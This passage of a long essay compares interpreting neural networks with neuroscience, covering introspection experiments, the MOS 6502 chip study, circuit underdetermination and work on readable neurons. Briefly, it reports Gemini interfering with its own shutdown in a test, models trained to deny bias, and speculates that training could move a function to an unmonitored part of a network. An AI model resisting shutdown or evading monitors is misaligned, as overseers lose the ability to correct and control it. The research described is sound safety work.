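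Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can depend on the model's internal state and still be false. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" to an earlier point in the conversation, the model said the word was intentional. Its report apparently depended on whether its earlier activations indicated a plan to write the word, so altering them led to a false report.

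Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such reports in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, one set of features produces "no" by default and other features suppress that set when they detect a disturbance. The ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of moderate-strength injections. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid much of what it could detect.

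Critics have objected that disturbing a model's activations might make it more inclined to answer "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by altering a model's activations at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and asking it which position they had changed. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three open models chose correctly between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had kept only the concepts that each model located best, so these figures overstate how well the models locate concepts in general. Random disturbances of the same size did not produce accurate reports.

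The models' reports also depended on details that should not have mattered. When nothing had changed, the Llama model correctly answered "none" 70% of the time if the positions were labeled 0 to 9 in order, but only 13% of the time if the same labels were shuffled. Zou and colleagues found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position it reports. By redirecting these heads, they could often make a model name a position where nothing had happened.

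#### Where the comparison with people holds up

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies the insides of networks, compares models with people more favourably in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. People can't explain a split-second jump into the street, he says, but they can describe their tastes fairly well. His student David Atkinson trained models on about a hundred ice cream choices made by an invented customer. Large models could then state in numbers how much the customer valued chocolate or a bigger cone, though they had seen only the choices. Early results suggest that this works when the model stores what it has learned in its earlier layers, and fails when it stores it too close to the output. Attempts to get models to report on individual neurons have largely failed.

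Training can also make models misreport for a reason that has little to do with limited self-knowledge. Bau imagines a bank's model that rejects a woman's loan application. When she asks whether it did so because of her sex, it replies that it does not know her sex. Developers train models not to show bias, so a model would learn to give this answer whether or not it was true. People have motives to deny prejudice too, but nobody adjusts every connection in their brains until they give the desired answer.

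But with a model, researchers can check the answer. Yida Chen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations, and used them to read a language model's estimates of its user's age, sex, education and income. That doesn't show that the model uses these estimates, but researchers can change one and see whether the decision changes. This weakens the reassuring argument. We accept not reading the surgeon's neurons partly because we can't, and that reason doesn't apply to a developer who has all of a model's activations.

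### What researchers can do with a network

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew most of his examples from networks that recognise images. Some of the advantages have held up better than others for language models.

The most obvious advantage of studying a network rather than a brain is that researchers can record every neuron, without noise, while the network responds to millions of inputs. They can collect more data from the same neurons the next day and find them unchanged. The same is true of language models. Bau says neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while researchers in his field can look at billions of signals within minutes. They then have to work out which signals matter. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to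 understand the circuits they found for a prompt of only tens of words.

Researchers can also read a network's weights, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues had to estimate the strengths of the fly's connections. Olah hoped that people could read algorithms directly off the weights, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their symmetry detector. That is much harder with billions of weights, and outsiders can't try it if a company keeps the weights secret. Harvard Magazine reported in 2024 that this secrecy made ChatGPT especially difficult for academics to study.

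Olah thinks people underrate the advantage of repeated weights. A typical image network applies the same detectors, such as one for curves, at every place in the picture. It therefore contains thousands of copies of each detector with identical weights, and understanding one copy is enough to understand them all. Human V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, the image network that Olah's group studied most, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, even on a generous definition of "early", so a small team can look at each one.

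Language models also reuse weights, applying the same ones at every position in a text, but they have many more distinct neurons. A model the size of Qwen3-32B has over a million. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working full-time could examine 1,000 neurons in about a month, but a million would take more than 80 years.

*If Anyone Builds It* describes how the research lab Transluce automated this work for Llama 3.1 8B. The lab recorded which texts most strongly activated each place in the network and trained another model to summarise them in English. When Llama answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing the activations for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* praises this achievement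 but points out that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to isn't the same as knowing everything about what one of them means.

Olah's fourth advantage has carried over least well. To find out what a neuron in an image network detects, a program can start with random noise and adjust the picture until the neuron responds strongly. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. If the adjusted picture shows a whole dog's head, the neuron probably detects heads, and if it shows only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears. Photographs can't separate these possibilities as easily, because heads and ears usually appear together.

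Small adjustments are harder to make to text than to images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word halfway between "dog" and "dig". Researchers therefore often rely on existing texts that activate a neuron, as Transluce did, but this brings back the ambiguity. Texts about September 11, for example, contain a date, an attack and the number 11, and the neuron might be responding to any of them.

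The ability to intervene freely has carried over best. Neuroscientists can switch certain neurons on or off with light, but anyone with a network's weights can set any activation to any value or edit a single connection. Bau is most excited by the what-if questions this allows. Suppose a model is assessing a patient with a ten-megabyte medical history. If researchers know how the model represents the patient's sex, they can change only that representation and see whether the recommendation changes, which nobody can do with a doctor.

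The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Neuroscientists can't share a neuron, because electrodes have to come out, animals die, and the next animal's brain has different neurons. Olah's colleagues all knew neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and could build on one another's findings. Anyone can share language models with public weights in this way, but only a company's own staff can share its closed models. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a finding about one may not hold for the next. Even Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds relied on different numbers of attention heads when He and colleagues tested them. But Zou and colleagues found heads with similar roles in three families of models from different companies.

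Olah also mentioned, as a bonus, that experiments on networks don't raise the moral questions that animal experiments do. Five years later, he listed the possibility that AI deserves moral consideration among his anxieties.

Olah gave that list in a keynote talk at Cosyne 2026, a neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The organisers did not post the talk online, at his request, but a neuroscientist who attended describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah urged the audience to help study language models, arguing that they are easier to study than brains and that if scientists can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain. The neuroscientist agreed, noting that researchers can freeze a model, reset it and run far more controlled tests than they could on a mouse, but thought the appeal was wrong for that audience, because many of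 them wanted to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

### Whether brains may be easier to understand after all

Olah's inference from models to brains works only if the system that is easier to examine is also easier to understand, and there is some reason to doubt this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) observes that neuroscientists became much better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a theory that links the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour. Complete recordings of a network may likewise fail to produce a theory of how it works.

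According to the doubtful argument, brains even have properties that make them easier to understand, such as being modular. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, is in the same place and does much the same job in everyone, and other vertebrates have one too. Most long-distance connections form before birth and stay roughly where they are. After a stroke, the tissue next to the damage may take over some of the lost functions, but they don't move to the other end of the brain. Findings about a region in one person therefore usually apply to other people.

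Nothing comparable fixes where a network's functions are located. Training can put a function in almost any layer, spread it over several or duplicate it, and another training run may put it somewhere else. This could matter if a network came under pressure to hide something. A frightened person with electrodes in her brain could perhaps learn to feel less fear, but she probably couldn't move the fear to a region without electrodes. In a network, further training might be able to move a function to a part that isn't being monitored.

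In brains, firing a neuron also uses energy and each connection takes up space, so there is pressure to keep activity brief and local, and each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Ordinary training usually penalizes a network little or not at all for using one more connection. Two results from small networks suggest that such a penalty can help. Shrinking the weights made the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues easier to read, and Lappalainen and colleagues predicted activity better in artificial networks with few connections.

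Neuroscience also had early successes that seem surprising if understanding depends mainly on access. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where a small electric current was so rewarding that the animals would work to get it. They had no wiring diagram, and their electrodes were far larger than a neuron. Other researchers later found such places in many species. If Anyone Builds It maintains that neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about their models, even though neuroscientists have much worse access to what they study. It attributes this partly to neuroscience being older and better funded. By the book's guess, about a thousand times as many people in early 2025 were working to make AI more capable as were trying to interpret it.

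*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) replies that language models are hard to interpret mainly because of what they learn, not because of the huge tables of numbers that people blame. Any system that predicts human text equally well has to represent most of what people write about, and the essay predicts that it would be just as hard to interpret at first. Every generally intelligent system we know of consists of a great many simple, connected units, so there may be no tidier alternative. Among such systems, networks that run in fixed steps on a digital computer are the easiest to interpret. Brains are harder because their neurons fire at irregular times and nobody can simply read the strength of a synapse.

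That reply is strongest against the idea that a different kind of machine would be easy to read. It does less to answer the point about modularity, because a disorganised brain would still be disorganised if researchers could read every synapse. But the successes cited in the sceptical argument are weak support for it. Olds and Milner found places where a current had a striking effect, but they didn't find the algorithm that a rat uses to learn from rewards. Researchers have achieved much the same with language models. Macar and colleagues removed a single direction and changed how readily a model reported injected thoughts. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought every conversation round to the bridge.

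The substantia nigra is also a convenient example. People mostly want to know how language models reason and use language, and in the brain those abilities depend heavily on the cortex, which is more uniform than the older structures beneath it. Researchers disagree about how far the cortex can reorganise itself. A fair comparison would be between what neuroscientists know about human reasoning and what AI researchers know about reasoning in models, and neither group has identified the algorithms involved.

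The two skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues are also a counterexample to the claim that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Both drew the same skull, but only the bred network was orderly inside. It was readable even though it, too, was a table of numbers on a digital computer. If brains are easier to understand than language models, the cause may be the way people train artificial networks more than the fact that they are artificial.

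## Whether seeing everything inside a system is enough to understand it

If people fail to understand brains mainly because they lack access to them, they should understand any machine they can open and measure completely. People have long doubted that such access is enough. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. He wrote that the visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. His argument is about perception, though, so the visitor might still work out the machine's algorithm, just as a visitor to a real mill can see how it grinds flour.

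In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) retells how the biologist gets a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each and listens for changes, such as a peculiar buzz. After many experiments, the biologist can draw boxes and arrows for the antenna, the circuit board and the speaker, but nobody could build a radio from the drawing. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. Both can examine the whole radio, but the engineer also has a theory of circuits and so knows what to look for.

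Brown extends the story to neuroscientists who find a computer. They record its voltages and the heat from its parts, then compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers. Activity in the processor and the disk controller is less closely linked in the broken machines, so the researchers can diagnose the fault, but they still don't know how a computer works.

### A chip with nothing hidden

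Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a study like this on a real chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the surface and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The reconstruction was accurate enough to run a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to run the opening seconds of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

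Engineers understand this chip at all of Marr's levels, so other explanations of it can be checked against a known answer. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that adds them. That unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover any of this hierarchy.

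They began with damage. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while damaging any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were fatal to two games, and 186 to only one. (These published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

The 186 transistors carry out small general-purpose steps that any game might use, though someone used to studying brain damage might conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Suppose a fault in one transistor makes the chip lose the 1 that it should carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, so that 8 + 8 comes out as 0 instead of 16. A game will fail to start only if it needs such a sum before its first frame. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that does, the experiment will link the transistor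 to *Donkey Kong*, even though a fourth game could easily need the same sum.

Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as the firing of a neuron. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire, so the pair plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were much more active at a certain brightness, but none of the five they singled out has a direct role in setting pixel brightness.

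Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs had almost none, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Recordings from neurons show the same combination, and researchers often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with simple switches. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence each other got some connections right, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

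Dimension reduction came closest to finding something an engineer would recognise. It summarises the activity of many components as a few underlying signals, in this case six for all 3,510 transistors. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but the clock runs whatever the chip is computing, so finding it reveals little about the computation.

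Complete access was useful in the study, because Jonas and Kording could predict the chip's behaviour perfectly by running a simulation that depended on somebody having mapped the wiring. But like the owner of an opaque copy of a neural network, they could predict the behaviour without being able to explain the algorithm behind it. They blame the methods rather than the chip, since engineering students learn how processors work every year.

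Starting up a video game is arguably a poor experiment, because it uses so many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording agree that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They point out that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one part of the brain. Researchers who study language models have more control, because they can write two prompts that differ in a single name and compare what happens inside, as He and colleagues did with their attention heads. The chip study is therefore a weaker warning about networks than about brains.

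Another reply is that people designed the chip, whereas evolution produced the brain. Jonas and Kording accept this as a reason for caution, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The chip has one kind of transistor, no randomness and a clear layout, which should make it easier to analyse. For trained networks, the difference could make analysis harder or easier. An engineer knows to look for adders in a processor, but nobody has a similar list of parts for a language model. On the other hand, units in a network sometimes respond to something recognisable, such as dogs or dates, and there is no reason to expect that of a transistor.

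### One network with many explanations

Even a researcher who guesses the right algorithm needs a way to confirm it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of an explanation rule out all but one candidate. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, was trained to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

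There is more than one way for a network to tell whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It could check whether at least one is on and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first condition holds. Or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" and answer yes if it finds either. The two methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

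A unit can have several interpretations even when we can see all its activations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count anything above 0.5 as a yes, the unit indicates whether at least one input is on. If we raise the cut-off to 1.5, it indicates whether both are. More measurements of the same unit won't help us choose between these interpretations, because we already know every value it takes.

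Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behave like its intermediate steps. They used *interchange interventions*, which replace some activations with those the same network produces on a different input. If certain units encode whether both inputs are on, replacing their activations should affect the network's output just as changing that value would affect the algorithm's. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

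These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is, since many of the explanations are close variants of one another. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it an easy test for an explanation to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, fewer explanations passed, at least up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was correct either.

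This is a different kind of underdetermination from the cases where researchers could see only a network's outputs or a few of its neurons. Here they could see everything inside the network. Nobody disputes what its numbers are, and it does only one thing with them, but it is still unclear which simpler algorithm that computation amounts to.

Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) checked whether something similar happens there in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave Pythia models a copying task, in which the model reads sixteen random words, then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. An automatic method went through the connections between the model's components, replacing the signal on each with one from a prompt where the repetition was scrambled. If this made little difference, the method discarded the connection.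 The remaining connections were the circuit.

The researchers did this separately for words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and for a mixture. They ran each of these five conditions three times in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with words from the same band shared on average only 39% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 37%. Circuits for rarer words were also slightly larger in all but the smallest model. One could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

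Further tests suggested the opposite. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The copying mechanism also kept working after interchange interventions between bands. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models that used separate components for two rules, and the tests detected it.

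The problem of many valid circuits persists in language models, but in a milder form. The circuits appear to be different descriptions of one mechanism, which has spare connections that the search keeps or discards more or less by accident. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't look for differences at particular word positions or between features inside a component. They also didn't test whether incompatible algorithms would fit equally well, as they did in the more troubling part of the XOR result. They advise repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur.

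They also found that a common method of scoring a circuit can mislead researchers. The method keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Strong signals and important ones

Researchers who can't check every explanation usually start with the strongest patterns in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show that these patterns can be a poor guide to what a network computes. They describe a network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that depends on the inputs in a simple, additive way and a hard one that doesn't. The network reported both perfectly, even on new inputs. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the hard one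 for only about 5%.

Variance grows with the square of a signal's size, so if the easy feature moves the activations between −3 and 3 and the hard one between −1 and 1, the easy one produces nine times as much variance. The output layer can compensate by giving the weaker signal larger weights. Someone who plots the directions of greatest variance will then see two neat clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one, even though the network depends equally on both.

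Comparisons between networks go wrong for the same reason. On a standard measure of similarity, a network that computes both features scores as very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Even two networks trained on the same hard task may not score as very similar. Many studies use similar measures to compare networks with brains, so a good match could mean mainly that both represent the same easy features.

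Lampinen and colleagues identify two causes of the gap in signal strength between easy and hard features. Networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier end up with stronger signals. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature such as XOR can also have several quite different representations, and a network may spread the feature's signal over more than one of them.

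In the extreme case, the activations could look meaningless. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so an observer could record every step of an orderly computation and recognise nothing. A system therefore does not have to represent what it computes in a form that an observer can recognise. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why ordinary networks have more readable activations.

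Changing the activations and watching the output is a better test than looking for patterns, but researchers usually change the patterns they have already found. They can confirm that the easy feature matters without learning about the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible. In their example, this would show that something is missing, because the easy feature explains only one of the network's two answers. A language model would be much harder to describe this fully, because nobody can list everything it does.

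### Too many experiments

In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman observes that neuroscience and machine learning have been adopting each other's methods. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict brain activity. Machine-learning researchers, who used to care mostly about prediction, now use methods like those of neuroscience to look for circuits. Gershman expects neither change to produce understanding by itself.

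The objection to relying on prediction is that it can succeed without identifying causes. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, raises dopamine and relieves symptoms, but it can also cause headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. If the patients take a painkiller, the headaches stop but the improvement remains, so the prediction fails. In the view Gershman describes, a causal explanation has to keep predicting correctly when somebody intervenes, so finding one means measuring and changing the parts of a system.

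The objection to searching for circuits is that a complete search could take far too many experiments. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, silencing only one has no effect, so a researcher has to silence both to discover what they do. With more backups, the researcher has to try larger groups. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. At a million experiments a second, fifty neurons would take about 36 years, and every additional neuron would double the time. Gershman cites results showing that the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit comprehensively grows exponentially in the worst case, and that settling for an approximate understanding doesn't remove the difficulty.

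Jonas and Kording damaged only one transistor at a time, so they tested none of the chip's roughly 6.2 million pairs. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter could have been backups for each other.

But a worst case need not be typical. The weights in the symmetry-detecting network of Rumelhart and colleagues followed such a regular pattern that people could explain the network without silencing any part of it. Narrower questions also take much less work to answer. For example, He and colleagues could certify by experiment whether a few attention heads are enough for a task. Gershman's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to understand a large network by testing its parts in every combination, but weaker against people who expect the network to have some regularity they can exploit. Recent work on single neurons gives those people some encouragement.

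### Whether single neurons are readable after all

For several years, most researchers believed that studying individual neurons was the wrong way to understand a network. For example, one neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

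Nick Cammarata, whose estimate for Qwen3-32B appears above, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition but now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

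Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities in language models to how the models develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that the strings it detects are unrelated.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It also depends on what the auditor counts as one job and how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the auditor must decide whether those belong together. Cammarata advises readers to treat the figure as a rough indication.

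Other evidence supports a more modest form of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", which connects these otherwise unrelated topics. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

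They also addressed the objection that models spread each fact over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If that holds widely, facts can still be read from a model's neurons even though each fact is spread over many of them.

Even so, understanding each neuron may not be enough to understand the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In the model tested for sparsity, switching off the least active 92% or so of neurons in the specialised blocks chosen for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models.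 Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Even with a description of each neuron, somebody would still have to work out how so many act together.

The descriptions also may not hold in every part of a network or in every situation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared set of activations through which layers pass information. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the results but notes that people wanted interpretability partly to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on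 ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

These findings weaken the case that networks are too tangled to understand, and also the case that lack of access was the obstacle. Researchers could always record InceptionV1's neurons. The findings came from changes in architecture and tools, and from studying what neurons do as well as what activates them. For the chip, the equivalent would be replacing the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" with "carries a 1 to the fifth digit". The new label is much better because it remains correct when someone loads another game. But a list of 3,510 such labels would still not explain how the chip runs a program.

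### Settling for explanations that are useful

One response to these difficulties is to stop aiming for a complete explanation. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was for years one of the best-known advocates of reverse-engineering networks. In 2025 he came to doubt that the most ambitious version would succeed, and his team announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. One reason for the change was that simpler probes worked better than sparse autoencoders when the team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts.

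Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for AI safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just reading what the model writes. For example, Gemini sometimes interfered with its own shutdown in a test, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. DeepMind researchers read its reasoning and varied the instructions. Without identifying any circuits, they found that its reasoning seemed confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority, and that it stopped interfering when the prompt made this clear. Engels and Nanda took the same approach to study why filtering training data failed to remove blackmail and date confusion. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, as Lindsey announced in December 2026.

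The pragmatic approach also makes the XOR result less worrying. Méloux and colleagues note that if people want explanations in order to predict and control a system, it may not matter that several pass the test. An engineer who wants to stop a fault can use any explanation that leads to a working repair. The choice matters again when conditions change, because explanations that made the same predictions in every case tested so far may make different ones in the next case.

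Cammarata and Nanda differ mainly on how much of a network people can realistically hope to explain, and a few more years of work on neurons may settle that. The drawback of Nanda's approach is that researchers can set measurable tasks only for problems somebody has already thought of, whereas a complete explanation would also reveal the others. But partial explanations can turn up surprises too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions about it, as intended, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

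## Changing the inside of a network to find out how it computes

Researchers can investigate how a neural network works by removing or replacing a part and seeing what changes. They can repeat this as often as they like, but it is easy to conclude too much from the results. Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have both been tempted to treat evidence for one claim about a mechanism as evidence for a stronger one. Their principles in effect rank claims by strength and require new evidence for each stronger claim.

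The two-name sentences that He and colleagues used to count attention heads make a good example. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Someone might make any of these claims about how a network gets this right:

1. Information is present: the activations show where the repeated name, John, first appeared.
2. The network uses it: that information affects the choice between Mary and John.
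3. A component matters: without a certain attention head, the network does worse.
4. The component has a particular role: that head copies the name it attends to into the prediction.
5. The roles fit together: some heads detect the repeated name, others steer the copying heads away from it, and the copying heads output the name that is left.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. Hu and colleagues don't require a study to start with the first claim, and they expect later results to lead researchers to revise earlier claims.

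Much of what is known about this example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a gap of d between two logits makes one word e^d times as probable as the other. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Most of the experiments below measure how this gap changes.

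### Probes: what the activations contain

To build a probe for this task, a researcher writes many two-name sentences, with the repeated name first in half of them and second in the other half. She records one layer's activations at the last word of each sentence. Without changing the network, she trains a simple model, often just a weighted sum, to predict from the activations whether the repeated name comes first or second, then tests it on new sentences.

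If the probe does well, a simple model can recover the information from the network. But the probe may do well partly because it has learned the task itself. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes *control tasks*, which check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. In the two-name task, the researcher could randomly label half the names red and half blue. If a probe learns these meaningless labels almost as well as it learns the order of the names, it may have memorised much of what it appears to have found.

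Even a genuine finding doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a probe might recover from the same activations that John gave a drink and not a book, but this doesn't help determine who received it. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. They also cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require.

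Researchers can also miss information by looking at the wrong scale. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task after leaving out every neuron that responded selectively to those details. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis that later results may overturn.

### Interchange interventions: what the network uses

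To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information inside the network. In an interchange intervention, she runs the network on two sentences and stores the activations. Then she runs the first sentence again, replaces some of its activations with those from the second, and runs the later layers as usual. Any change in the logit gap must have come through the activations she replaced.

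The meaning of the result depends on how the two sentences differ. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the names from the original sentence but moves the first John, so swapping activations with it tests whether the network uses position. Swapping with "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" tests whether the network uses the names themselves, because only the names change.

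Wang and colleagues made both kinds of swap in heads that detect the repeated name. Activations from sentences with different positions reduced the gap at least 88% as much as disrupting the next stage of the computation did. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it less than 8% as much. So the network mainly uses these heads for the position of the earlier John. A probe might have found both the name and the position there, but it could not have shown which one mattered.

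### Ablation: which components matter

*Ablation* means removing a component's output and measuring how much worse the network does. The result depends on what replaces that output. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on the component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results.

Instead, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that share a structure and each contain three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to". No name appears twice in these sentences, so the average contains no useful information about which name to choose. But it keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. If the gap falls after the replacement, the head matters for this task, compared with a version of it that lacks information about which name to choose.

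Neuroscientists have found that suddenly disabling part of a brain can make that part seem more important to a behavior than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small area in the zebra finch's brain that sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song. When they injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but they sounded like young birds that had not yet learned a song. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

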